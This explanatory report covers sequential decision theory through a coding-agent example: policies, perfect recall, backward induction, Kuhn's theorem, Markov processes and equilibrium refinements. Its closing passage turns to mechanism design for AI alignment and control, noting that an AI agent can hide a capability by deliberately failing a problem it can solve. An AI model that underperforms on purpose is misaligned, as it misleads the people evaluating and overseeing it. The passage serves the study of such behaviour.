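# Representing an AI agent's sequential decisions by one policy fixed before deployment

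## What does it mean to describe an agent by one policy?

An agent that acts several times in a row, such as a chess player, a firm, or a program that writes and releases software, faces what decision theorists call a sequential decision problem. Theorists can describe its behaviour step by step, asking what the agent chooses at each point given what it knows by then. Or they can write down one rule before the first move that assigns an action to every situation the agent could meet, and treat the whole run as carrying out that rule. Computer scientists call the rule a policy. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, mostly call it a strategy. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, list strategies, plans and policies as names for the same thing.

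Theorists often use the two descriptions interchangeably, and in many cases the difference doesn't matter. Identifying the cases where it does requires precise terms, which a small example can introduce.

### A coding agent that can test before it ships

A coding agent has just finished a piece of software. The code is good with probability 0.7 and bad with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which. It may run a test, which is never wrong. Then it either ships the code or holds it back. The reward is 10 for shipping good code, -20 for shipping bad code, and 0 for holding. Running the test subtracts 1 from the reward.

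A decision tree sets out these moves in the order they happen. The chance move comes first, because the code is already good or bad before the agent acts. On each of the two branches, the agent tests or skips the test, then ships or holds. The tree therefore has one chance point, six points where the agent moves, and eight endings. If the code is good, the endings are worth 10 (skip, ship), 0 (skip, hold), 9 (test, ship) and -1 (test, hold). If it is bad, they are worth -20, 0, -21 and -1 in the same order.

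A history is the sequence of moves leading to some point in the tree, for example "good, test, ship". *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) defines the extensive form using histories and treats the drawing of the tree as a convenience. The definition specifies the players, the possible histories, who moves after each unfinished history (chance counts as a mover), the probabilities of chance's moves, which histories each player can tell apart, and how each player ranks the endings. With only one player, the extensive form is a decision tree. *Representations of Games*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, introduces the extensive form as an extension of the single-agent decision tree to several agents.

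"What each player can tell apart" needs its own term. An information set is a group of points, all belonging to one player, that the player cannot distinguish given what it has observed; MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses simplified poker to illustrate the idea, a game in which each player's cards stay hidden from the other. The coding agent has four information sets:

- the start, which contains two points, because the agent cannot see whether the code is good or bad;
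- "untested", after it has skipped the test, which contains two points for the same reason;
- "test passed", which contains one point;
- "test failed", which also contains one.

The same actions must be available at every point of an information set. Otherwise, as Osborne and Rubinstein note, the player could work out where it was from its options.

### Sixteen policies, of which six differ

A policy assigns an action to each information set, or probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. The coding agent has two actions at each of four information sets, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies that don't randomise.

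Sixteen is in a sense too many, because a policy that skips the test still has to specify what the agent would do after a pass and after a fail, although an agent following it never sees either. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that this is more than anyone would ordinarily call a plan. They keep the full definition because some questions about rational play depend on what a player would do at points that its own earlier moves rule out. For other purposes, they drop the unused instructions and call the result a reduced strategy.

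Eight of the sixteen policies skip the test. These use only the "untested" instruction, so dropping the unused instructions leaves two distinct policies. The other eight run the test and never use the "untested" instruction, so they reduce to four.

| Policy, without idle instructions | Copies among the 16 | Payoff if code is good | Payoff if code is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip, ship | 4 | 10 | -20 | 1 |
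| Skip, hold | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test; ship if passed, hold if failed | 2 | 9 | -1 | 6 |
| Test; ship either way | 2 | 9 | -21 | 0 |
| Test; hold either way | 2 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Test; hold if passed, ship if failed | 2 | -1 | -21 | -7 |

The two middle payoff columns together form what Huntley and Troffaes call a gamble, which is a reward for each way the world might turn out. No two rows have the same gamble, so the merging stops at six. Merging by expected payoff alone would leave five, because an agent that holds untested code and one that tests but ships regardless both average 0. But the first gets 0 for certain, while the second gets 9 or -21, and it seems odd to call those the same policy.

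A table that lists complete policies and their payoffs is the normal form. With a single agent it has one row per policy. In a game, every player has a list of policies, and the table has a cell for each combination of them. The full table for the coding agent has sixteen rows, and the six-row version is its reduced normal form. (Differently shaped trees can lead to the same table, so the table does not always allow anyone to rebuild the tree.)

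Nobody could write out the table for a realistic agent. *Representations of Games* calculates that an agent that picks one of *d* actions after seeing *n* yes-or-no observations has *d* to the power 2ⁿ policies. If the coding agent saw ten separate test results before choosing to ship or hold, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ policies for this one decision, a 309-digit number. In practice, a policy is a program that computes each action when it is needed, and the table is a way of thinking about what the program does.

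### Judging from the start and judging at the moment of acting

Each way of describing the agent has its own way of evaluating what it does. Ex ante evaluation scores whole policies using the beliefs held before the first move. For the coding agent, this means using the 0.7 throughout and comparing the entries in the last column of the table. The best entry is 6, for the policy of testing, then shipping after a pass and holding after a fail.

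Act-time evaluation compares the actions at each information set using the beliefs the agent has on reaching it. After a pass, the agent is certain that the code is good, so it ships, which is worth 9 against -1 for holding. After a fail, it holds, because shipping is worth -21 and holding is worth -1. If it skips the test, it still believes the code is good with probability 0.7, so it ships, which is worth 1 on average against 0 for holding. Given these later choices, testing at the start is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (-1) = 6 and skipping is worth 1, so the agent tests.

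Both evaluations lead to the same behaviour here. This is an instance of a general result, which needs conditions and a proof. The evaluations still don't agree on everything. Two of the sixteen policies score 6 ex ante, and they differ only in whether the agent would ship or hold untested code. They tie ex ante because an agent following either policy never reaches that choice, but act-time evaluation scores shipping 1 higher than holding.

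One condition for the agreement is perfect recall, meaning that the agent never forgets what it knew or did. Osborne and Rubinstein define this using a record of experience, which lists in order the information sets the player has passed through in a history and the actions it took at them. A tree has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set have the same record. The coding agent's tree has perfect recall. Its only information sets with more than one point are the start, where the record holds no earlier action, and "untested", where the record is "start, skip" whether the code is good or bad. Suppose instead that something wipes the agent's working memory after the first step, so that it no longer knows whether it ran a test, let alone the result. All four points where it ships or holds would then fall into one information set, some with the record "start, skip" and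 others with "start, test", so perfect recall would fail.

Perfect recall is different from perfect information, which requires a player to know everything that has happened so far. The coding agent with untested code lacks perfect information because it does not know the outcome of the chance move. It still has perfect recall, because it never knew that outcome and has forgotten nothing.

### A policy is not a list of acts

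A policy fixed in advance can still let the agent respond to what it later observes, unlike a fixed list of acts, which the agent works through regardless of what it sees. The coding agent has four such lists: skip and ship (worth 1), skip and hold (0), test and ship (0), and test and hold (-1). The best list skips the test, because testing lowers the value by 1 and the result can't change what the agent does next.

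The best policy is worth 6. The whole difference of 5 comes from the instruction "ship if passed, hold if failed". The designer or the agent can settle this instruction before anyone knows the result, and the action will still depend on the result. Huntley and Troffaes give an everyday example with almost the same tree. A walker in the Lake District can take a waterproof or leave it at home. Taking it gives 10 units of utility in rain and 15 in dry weather, while leaving it gives 5 and 20. For one unit, the walker can buy a newspaper with tomorrow's forecast. One complete plan is to buy the paper, take the waterproof if it forecasts rain, and leave it otherwise. The walker can adopt this plan the evening before, and whether they take the waterproof will still depend on the forecast. Unlike the coding agent's test, the forecast can be wrong, and Huntley and Troffaes assign no probabilities.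 Neither difference changes the number of plans, which is six in both cases when idle instructions are left out.

Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a plan made once and for all "can cover unlimited contingencies", but that a model in which players choose only once gives them no chance to reconsider after some of the events have happened. This is a loss only if the agent would ever want to reconsider, and the coding agent, as described, would not.

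### Who has the policy, and in what sense

So far this report has used the phrase "the agent has a policy" without explaining it. An observer, a designer and the agent itself could each say "the coding agent's policy is to test, and to ship only after a pass" and mean something different.

The observer means it as a description. The sentence is true if the agent would test, ship after a pass and hold after a fail. Nobody needs to have chosen this behavior or thought about it. An agent that ships everything untested also has a policy in this sense, though a worse one. According to *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet, 2012), most formal work on how players reason about one another in games with several moves treats strategies this way, as objective facts about what a player would do at every history, including those that never occur. It is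 rather unclear what would settle a claim about what a human player would do in a situation that never came up, but a tester can often put a copy of a program into the situation and watch what it does.

For the designer, a policy is an option to select. She picks the row of the table worth 6 and builds an agent to match. On this reading the normal form is a literal description, because she chooses once and her options are complete policies. *Representations of Games* allows for this reading by noting that an "action" in a normal-form game can be a whole controller, the program that runs the agent. The designer evaluates policies ex ante, using her own beliefs and payoffs, without considering any view the agent may have.

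On the remaining reading, the agent chooses the policy for itself. Battigalli and colleagues object that a strategy "cannot be chosen, only planned", as they put it in the abstract of the published version, *Strategies and Interactive Beliefs in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and Di Tillio, 2013). They argue that, unless the agent hands its moves over to a device that executes them mechanically, it controls only its first move at the start and will choose the later ones when it reaches them. If it could bind itself beforehand, the binding would be another move and would belong in a larger game tree. At the start the agent can have a plan, which they take to be a set of beliefs about what it would do at each point.

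If a plan is a set of beliefs, it can be wrong, so Battigalli and colleagues split rationality into two requirements. Rational planning concerns only beliefs. It requires the agent, at every point where it would move, to assign probability zero to any action that does not maximise its expected payoff from there on. Material consistency requires that, along the path that actually occurs, the agent never takes an action to which its plan assigned probability zero. Suppose a coding agent's best action after a fail is to hold. If it plans to hold but ships anyway after seeing a fail, it has planned rationally but violated material consistency. An agent that plans to ship whatever the result, and does, meets the consistency requirement despite planning badly.

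Some claims are true on one reading and false on another. "The policy will not change once the agent is running" is true of a program that its designer has frozen, but may well be false of a plan, which the agent can revise at any step. "The policy is the best available" may be true of the policy the designer selected but false of the agent's actual behavior, if the program has a bug. "The agent follows its policy" is trivial for an observer, because the policy describes whatever the agent does, but for a planner it is a substantive claim about self-control.

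A strategy is harder to interpret when there are other players. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a game in which player 1 can either end the game immediately for a payoff of 2 or let player 2 move, after which player 1 may get another turn. Player 1 can get at most 1 if player 2 moves, so she ends the game. Her strategy still includes an action for the second turn, though she will never take it. They suggest interpreting that action as player 2's belief about what she would do there. But then player 1 can't be said to choose her strategy, because part of it is player 2's belief.

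The choice of reading can change what follows from a theorem's assumptions. Battigalli and colleagues show this with two firms, Ann and Bob, that each produce a high or a low quantity. Ann goes first, and Bob sees her choice before making his. If Ann produces high, she gets 3 and Bob gets 1 when he produces low, and both get 0 when he produces high. If Ann produces low, both get 2 when Bob produces low, and Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 when he produces high. Bob therefore does best by choosing the opposite of Ann's quantity. If both firms are rational and Ann is certain at the start that Bob is rational, does she produce high?

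If strategies are objective descriptions, Ann produces high. A rational Bob's strategy includes answering high with low, so Ann's certainty that he is rational covers that reply, and she compares 3 with 1. If strategies are plans, she might produce low. She may begin certain that she will produce low and that Bob will answer with high, which is a rational answer. Her initial certainty about his rationality then covers only that path, so she may still believe that he would answer high with high and leave her with 0. In that case she produces low, and every assumption holds. To restore the usual conclusion that she produces high, Battigalli and colleagues have to add the assumption that Ann would go on believing in Bob's rationality after either of her own moves. They object that the descriptive reading includes this extra assumption without stating it, though they do not claim that the reading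 is a mistake.

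## When is choosing once as good as choosing at every step?

Ann's choice was difficult because she had to predict how Bob would answer each of her moves. An agent that faces only chance does not have this difficulty. The coding agent gets 6 whether it picks a complete policy at the start or picks its actions one at a time. The two methods agree in every finite decision tree if the agent maximises expected utility, has perfect recall, and meets some further conditions. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which is mostly about what goes wrong when the agent forgets, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) mention this result as well known. The proof in their appendix splits the value of a policy at a single information set, and the argument is short when the agent has perfect recall.

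### Splitting a policy's value at one information set

Take a policy and an information set I. Some runs of the agent pass through I and the rest miss it, so the ex ante value U of the policy is a sum of two parts:

U = M + P(I) × V(I)

M is the contribution to the expected payoff from runs that miss I. P(I) is the probability that the agent reaches I if it follows the policy. V(I) is the conditional value, the average payoff of the runs that pass through I. To compute V(I), the agent uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each point in I given that it has reached I. It then averages the expected payoffs of following the policy from each point, weighted by these probabilities.

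Suppose the designer now rewrites the instructions at I and at every information set that can follow I, and touches nothing else. Perfect recall guarantees that neither M nor P(I) moves:

- The agent cannot pass through I twice in one run, because its record of experience would be longer the second time. The sum therefore counts each run once.
- If one point of an information set comes after I, then every point of that set does, because all of them share the same record and I appears in it. The new instructions therefore never apply to a run that misses I, and M stays as it was.
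- The probability of reaching each point of I depends on chance and on the instructions before I, which the designer left alone. P(I) stays the same, and so do the agent's beliefs at I.

Only V(I) can change, and so

U(new) − U(old) = P(I) × [V(I) under the new policy − V(I) under the old one]

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) uses the same cut-and-paste step and writes fIg for the plan that follows f from I onward and g everywhere else.

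We can check the formula against the coding agent's table. The policy "test; ship either way" is worth 0. Replacing "ship" with "hold" after a fail raises the conditional value there from -21 to -1, and the agent sees a fail with probability 0.3. By the formula, the policy's value should therefore rise by 0.3 × 20 = 6, which matches the table's value of 6 for "test; ship if passed, hold if failed".

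One half of the theorem is that an ex ante optimal policy is also optimal at every information set it reaches with positive probability, judged by the beliefs the agent has on arriving there. This property is called dynamic consistency, or time consistency in Piccione and Rubinstein's terms. If a different continuation had a higher conditional value at one of these sets, switching to it there would raise the policy's ex ante value by the probability of reaching the set times the gain in conditional value, so the original policy would not have been optimal.

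The other half of the result is that a policy that is optimal at every information set it reaches is also optimal ex ante. Chance alone determines how likely the agent is to make its first move at any given information set. The ex ante value is the average of the conditional values at these first sets, weighted by those probabilities, plus a fixed contribution from runs in which the agent never moves. A policy that is best at each of these sets therefore has the highest possible ex ante value. The coding agent has only one such set, the start, which it reaches for certain. *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) states both halves together: with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

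Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that, if an agent has perfect recall, there is no need to ask when it makes its decision or how far it can commit to that decision, because the policy that was best beforehand stays best while the agent carries it out.

### Working backward from the end

The theorem lets an agent check a policy, but the agent still has to find one. It can do so by backward induction, which settles the last choices first. This requires beliefs at every information set, including sets that the eventual policy will never reach. For a single agent, perfect recall determines these beliefs. The probability of reaching a point is the product of the chance probabilities and the agent's own action probabilities along the way. With perfect recall, all points in an information set follow the same actions by the agent, so the agent's factor is the same for each and cancels when it computes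 its beliefs. At "untested", the coding agent therefore assigns 0.7 to good code under any policy, even one that would never skip the test.

Write V\*(I) for the best conditional value the agent can get from I. Then

V\*(I) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(I, a) + Σ P(J | I, a) × V\*(J) ]

The sum runs over the information sets J at which the agent could move next. The term r(I, a) adds up the payoffs of the endings that follow a without another move by the agent, each weighted by its probability. At the last information sets there is no J, so the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff. It then works back one step, treating the values it has just found as payoffs.

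The backward solution is optimal by induction. Suppose it is best at every set J after I. Any other policy that takes an action a at I has value r(I, a) plus an average of its conditional values at the sets J, none of which exceeds V\*(J). It therefore does no better than taking a and then following the backward solution, which is no better than following the backward solution from I onward. Repeating the argument back to the start shows that the backward solution is best there, which means it is ex ante optimal.

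The act-time evaluation of the coding agent was a small backward induction. It settled each choice between shipping and holding before it compared testing with skipping, and it reached the same value, 6, as a search of the whole table. Searching the table takes sixteen evaluations, while backward induction takes four comparisons, one at each information set. With ten yes-or-no test results, backward induction takes 1,024 comparisons, while a full search covers 2¹⁰²⁴ policies.

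In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) made this saving the basis of a general method. He described the classical approach as listing every feasible policy, computing the return from each and taking the largest. He attributed its computational burden to "a demand for too much information". An agent that knows what to do in its present state does not yet need to know its later decisions. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the initial state and initial decisions, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the resulting state.

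Taken literally, the principle requires more than ex ante optimality guarantees. One of the two policies that tie at 6 would hold untested code, which scores 1 less than the best choice once the agent has skipped the test. By the splitting formula, this mistake does not lower the policy's ex ante score, because the policy reaches "untested" with probability 0, and 0 × 1 = 0. If the agent accidentally skipped the test one time in a hundred, the mistake would lower the score by 0.01 and the policy would no longer be optimal. An ex ante optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to satisfy Bellman's principle only at the sets it reaches, while a policy built by backward induction satisfies it everywhere, because backward induction selects the best choice at "untested" whether or not the agent will get there.

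A much larger mistake can also go undetected in off-path instructions. Suppose the agent's policy is to skip the test and ship, and to hold after either result if it ever runs the test. This policy is worth 1. Changing only the first action leads to testing and then holding, which is worth -1, and changing "ship" to "hold" at "untested" lowers the value to 0. No single change at a set the policy reaches improves it, yet its value is 5 below that of the best policy. The mistake is the instruction to hold after a pass, which is off-path. Battigalli points out that, in general, improving such a policy may require a different action at one set together with new instructions at sets that only the new action opens up. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a "no single improvement" property, by which a strategy is optimal if no change to one prescribed action raises the conditional payoff. This test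 of optimality works only if it covers every information set, including the off-path ones.

### Using states instead of whole histories

A tree keeps every history separate, even when two histories leave the agent in the same position. A Markov decision process merges them. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. These depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, and the agent can see which state it is in. If the run has no fixed end, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of later rewards so that the total stays finite. The recursion then becomes Bellman's equation:

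V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

If there is no last step to work back from, the agent can solve for V by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most some amount at every state, their results differ by at most γ times that amount, so with repeated substitution all guesses converge to the same solution. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this solution is unique, and that a policy choosing a maximising action in each state is optimal from every state. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every step, and it can be deterministic.

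In a variant of the coding agent example, the agent can discard a draft that fails its test and write a new one, which is again good with probability 0.7. It discounts each further round by a factor of 0.9. Shipping an untested draft is still worth 1, and giving up is worth 0. Testing is worth -1 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.9 × V = 6 + 0.27V, where V is the value of holding an untested draft. Starting from a guess of V = 0, repeated substitution gives 6, 7.62, 8.06 and 8.18, and converges to 6/0.73, or about 8.22. This is more than the agent gets from shipping untested or giving up, so the optimal policy is to test every draft, rewrite after a failure and ship the first draft that passes. Written as a complete plan for a tree, the same policy would need infinitely many instructions, one for each possible number of failures.

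Optimality from every state is a stronger property than ex ante optimality, because it also covers states the agent would never reach from its actual starting point. Under the test in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when its own values solve Bellman's equation. A policy that prescribes a bad action in a state the agent never reaches fails this test, even if its value from the actual starting point is as high as possible.

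With a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many are left. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the equations for finite and infinite horizons, and in the finite case the values and the policy have a time index. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that when the probabilities change over time, a clock can be added to the state instead. It also notes that the complete past always qualifies as a state, though using it compresses nothing.

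A good state can be compact, as in Bellman's gold-mining problem. An owner has two mines and one fragile machine. Each time the machine works in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or breaks for good, with probabilities that depend on the mine. The state is the amount of gold left in each mine, and the best choice is the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman adds that Karlin and Shapiro found more complicated processes in which such a simple rule fails. So the equation makes the choice depend only on the state, but the rule for choosing may still be complicated.

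### When the agent cannot see the state

The original coding agent does not know whether its code is good, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the state is hidden. Its policy can depend on everything it has seen and done, and *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) notes that the space of such policies grows exponentially with the length of the run. The trees in Farina's *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces* (2021) cover these problems as long as the policy conditions on the entire history, so the equivalence applies to POMDPs.

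The agent usually needs much less than its full history. Its belief is the probability it assigns to each hidden state given its past observations and actions. This belief can serve as the state of a new, fully observable decision process. As *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) describes, the next observation is random, but once it arrives, Bayes' rule determines the new belief exactly.

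Suppose the coding agent's test passes good code with probability 0.9 and bad code with probability 0.2. If b is the agent's belief that the code is good, shipping is worth 10b − 20(1 − b) = 30b − 20, leaving aside test fees already paid, so the agent should ship when b is above 2/3. One pass moves b from 0.7 to about 0.91, and the agent ships. One fail moves it from 0.7 to about 0.23, and the agent holds. If the tests err independently, a pass and a fail in either order move it to about 0.57, and the agent holds. Ten such tests have 1,024 possible histories but lead to only 11 possible beliefs, one for each number of passes.

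*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that policies based on the full history and policies based on the belief can achieve the same expected returns. An agent with the history can always compute its belief, so it can follow any belief-based policy. Conversely, every history-based policy has a belief-based counterpart, which may vary over time, with the same probabilities for beliefs and actions at each step and therefore the same expected reward.

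### Randomising once or at every step

An agent that randomises can also choose once or at every step. A mixed strategy randomly picks one complete policy before the first move, while a behavioural strategy randomly picks an action separately at each information set. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two are equivalent if the agent has perfect recall. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem as a guarantee that every mixed strategy then has a behavioural strategy that gives the same probability distribution over the endings.

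The construction is a division. For an information set I, add up the probabilities that the mixed strategy gives to policies whose own actions lead towards I, and call the total Q(I). These are the policies under which the agent would reach I if chance and the other players cooperated. Then add up the probabilities of those among them that also choose action a at I, and call this Q(I, a). The behavioural strategy chooses a at I with probability

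b(a | I) = Q(I, a) / Q(I)

If Q(I) is zero, the agent never gets to I and any probabilities will do.

Multiplying the agent's choice probabilities along a path shows why this works. Suppose the agent takes a₁ at I₁ and next moves at I₂. With perfect recall, the policies that lead towards I₂ are exactly those that lead towards I₁ and choose a₁ there, so Q(I₂) = Q(I₁, a₁). Each numerator in the product therefore cancels the next denominator, leaving the total probability of the policies that take all the agent's actions on the path. This is the probability that the original mixed strategy takes those actions. Chance moves contribute the same factor whether the agent chooses once or at every step.

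Suppose the coding agent draws "test; ship if passed, hold if failed" with probability 0.5, "skip, ship" with 0.3 and "test; ship either way" with 0.2. The behavioural version tests with probability 0.7. If the test passes, it always ships, because both testing policies do. If the test fails, it holds with probability 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, and ships with probability 2/7. The formula leaves out the "skip, ship" policy's instruction for a failed test because an agent following that policy never runs the test. The mixed strategy is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.3. In the behavioural version, testing is worth 30/7 on average, so the total is 0.7 × 30/7 + 0.3 × 1, which is also 3.3.

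*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) also states the converse. To turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one, the agent makes all its draws in advance, one for each information set, and writes down the resulting policy. But several mixed strategies can lead to the same behavioural one. An agent that tosses a coin between "test; ship either way" and "test; hold either way" ships half the time after a pass and half the time after a fail. So does an agent that tosses a coin between "test; ship if passed, hold if failed" and "test; hold if passed, ship if failed". Both mixed strategies are worth -0.5. They differ in how they pair the instruction for a pass with the instruction for a fail, and no single run reveals both instructions.

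Kuhn's theorem also applies to players who face opponents, and it can let them describe a strategy with fewer numbers. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of Extensive-Form Games*, counts the plans in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. For each card, the first player can bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call a bet, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. The second player has 64. A mixed strategy for the first player needs a probability for each of the 27 plans, but a behavioural strategy needs only 12 numbers, the probabilities of two actions at each of six decision points. Farina's sequence form also uses 12 numbers, but each is the product of the player's own action probabilities up to a given action, which is the Q(I, a) in the division above.

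A single agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise, unlike a poker player, whose opponents could exploit predictable play. The value of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the values of complete policies, so it cannot exceed the value of the best one. By Kuhn's theorem, the same limit applies to behavioural strategies. The behavioural case can also be proved directly. With everything else fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities at any one information set, so moving all the probability there to the best action never lowers it. The agent can repeat this at each information set until no randomness is left. In the example, replacing the mixture worth 3.3 with its best component gives 6. If two policies tie, the agent may randomise between them, but it gains nothing by doing so.

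### The conditions

The equivalence between choosing once and choosing at every step depends on six conditions.

- The agent has stable expected-utility preferences. The formula uses the same payoffs at the start and at I, and it combines conditional values by weighting them with probabilities. An agent whose tastes shift over time, or one that ranks gambles by some other rule, can come to dislike its own plan.
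- The agent has perfect recall. This is sufficient but stronger than necessary. Piccione and Rubinstein prove the equivalence for an agent that may forget what it did, provided it remembers everything it observed. As Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, reports, his earlier *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) weakened the condition further: the agent may also forget observations, so long as it forgets some of its own past actions along with them. Other kinds of forgetting can separate the best plan from the best action.
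- The agent foresees every observation it might make, though not which one it will make. A policy cannot contain an instruction for a test result that nobody thought of. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends Kuhn's theorem to players who are unaware of parts of the game, using a collection of trees instead of one. That result concerns ways of randomising, however, and does not supply the missing instruction.
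- Payoffs depend on acts alone. The tree attaches a payoff to each ending, so two policies that lead to the same ending get the same reward there. If someone pays the agent for what it would have done elsewhere, an instruction can matter even when the agent never carries it out.
- Nobody reacts to the policy itself. The proof holds the chance probabilities fixed while the designer changes the instructions. Another player whose behaviour is already fixed can count as part of chance, even if that player responds to the agent's acts. A player who reads or predicts the policy and adjusts to it cannot.
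- Computation is free. With perfect recall, an ex ante optimum takes only polynomial time in the size of the tree, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note, but the tree itself may be enormous. Beliefs do not always help, since according to *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) the exact update is intractable when there are very many hidden states. An agent that pays for its thinking has a reason to wait: after a pass, it no longer needs to work out what it would have done after a fail.

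## Which incentives vanish when later moves are folded into one choice?

A bad off-path instruction doesn't lower the coding agent's score, because the agent never reaches that choice and nobody else takes the instruction into account. With a second player, however, what one player would do in a situation that never arises can determine what the other does now, even though it has zero weight in the first player's ex ante score.

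### A threat that costs nothing to make

The standard example is the entry game. One firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates it or fights a price war. The payoffs, with the entrant's first, are (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (1, 1) if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and (-1, -1) if it enters and the incumbent fights. Each firm has one information set and two policies, so the normal form has four cells.

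| | Accommodate any entry | Fight any entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Enter | 1, 1 | -1, -1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can raise its ex ante payoff by changing only its own policy. "Enter, accommodate" is an equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 1 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 1 to -1 by fighting. "Stay out, fight" is also an equilibrium because the entrant would drop from 0 to -1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 with either policy. The other two cells are not equilibria because the entrant would gain by switching in both.

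The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out, because if the entrant came in, the incumbent would get -1 from fighting and 1 from not fighting. The table does not show this because, by the splitting formula, the loss from fighting is multiplied by the probability of reaching the incumbent's information set. Planning to fight lowers the incumbent's conditional value there by 2, but the probability of reaching that set is 0, so its ex ante payoff falls by 0 × 2 = 0.

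A single agent with perfect recall can always escape a bad off-path instruction by comparing all its complete policies, but the threat here remains in equilibrium even after each firm has compared all its policies, taking the other's as given. Randomising makes this worse, if anything, because it allows a range of such equilibria. When the incumbent fights with probability q, entering is worth 1 − 2q, so the entrant is content to stay out for any q of at least 1/2.

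### Testing the moves that nobody makes

Reinhard Selten proposed a remedy in 1965. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point, includes everything that can follow, and does not split any information set. Policies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. In the entry game, the incumbent is the only player in the subgame that starts after entry. Fighting is not optimal there, so only "enter, accommodate" is subgame perfect. Selten's condition repeats the ex ante test at the start of each subgame.

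Some information sets don't start a subgame. Suppose the entrant can open a large shop or a small one, with the same payoffs for either size, and the incumbent learns only that the entrant has opened a shop. The incumbent's information set then has two points, and the only subgame is the whole game. "Stay out, fight" therefore counts as subgame perfect, although fighting is still worse for the incumbent by 2 at either point.

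Selten's answer in 1975 was trembling-hand perfection. He required every player to take every available action at every information set with at least some small probability, as if its hand might slip. Policies are trembling-hand perfect if they are the limit of equilibria of these perturbed games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. If the entrant enters by mistake one time in a hundred, a plan to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so the incumbent fights no more often than the minimum requires. If that minimum is also one time in a hundred, entering is worth 0.98, so the entrant enters on purpose. The same reasoning works when the incumbent can't see the size of the shop.

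In Selten's test, slips happen independently at each information set, even when the same player moves at several of them. If slips applied to complete policies instead, one slip could combine a bad first move with a bad later move, so an opponent who saw the first would have reason to expect the second. The test would be weaker, because some policies that are not subgame perfect would pass.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson took a more direct route in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which states the beliefs explicitly. It consists of a policy for each player and, for every information set, probabilities over the points in it. Two requirements apply:

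- Sequential rationality: at every information set, the rest of the mover's policy maximises its conditional value, given those beliefs and the other players' policies.
- Consistency: the beliefs are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every action has positive probability and the policies approach the ones in question.

In the splitting formula, the ex ante test multiplies each change in V(I) by P(I), which may be zero. Trembling-hand perfection makes every P(I) positive. Sequential equilibrium drops P(I) and compares values of V(I) directly, using consistency to supply beliefs at sets of probability zero, where Bayes' rule can't. Every trembling-hand perfect combination of policies is part of a sequential equilibrium. The converse holds for almost all payoffs but can fail otherwise, because sequential equilibrium doesn't require an action to stay optimal when small mistakes are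 possible.

Consistency requires the coding agent's belief at "untested" to be 0.7 under any policy, but it hardly restricts the incumbent's belief about the size of the shop. Suppose that fighting a small shop now gives the incumbent 1.5 instead of -1, and let b be its probability that the shop is small. Fighting is worth 1.5b − (1 − b) = 2.5b − 1, which is at least as good as the 1 from accommodating if b is 0.8 or more. Such a belief is consistent, because entering small by mistake could be far more common than entering large by mistake. So the threat to fight is possible again, though this time the incumbent would carry it out if it held that belief. The two requirements don't determine whether it should hold it.

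### Lying and then disobeying

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to act as a designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities the designer doesn't know. On one of the paper's readings, a preference is shorthand for coherent behavior, so the analysis doesn't have to assume that a model wants things in any deep sense.

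An agent's type in the framework consists of the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the state of the world, and the quality of the private information it will get. An agent can hide a capability, for example by deliberately failing a hard problem it can solve, but it can't fake a capability it lacks.

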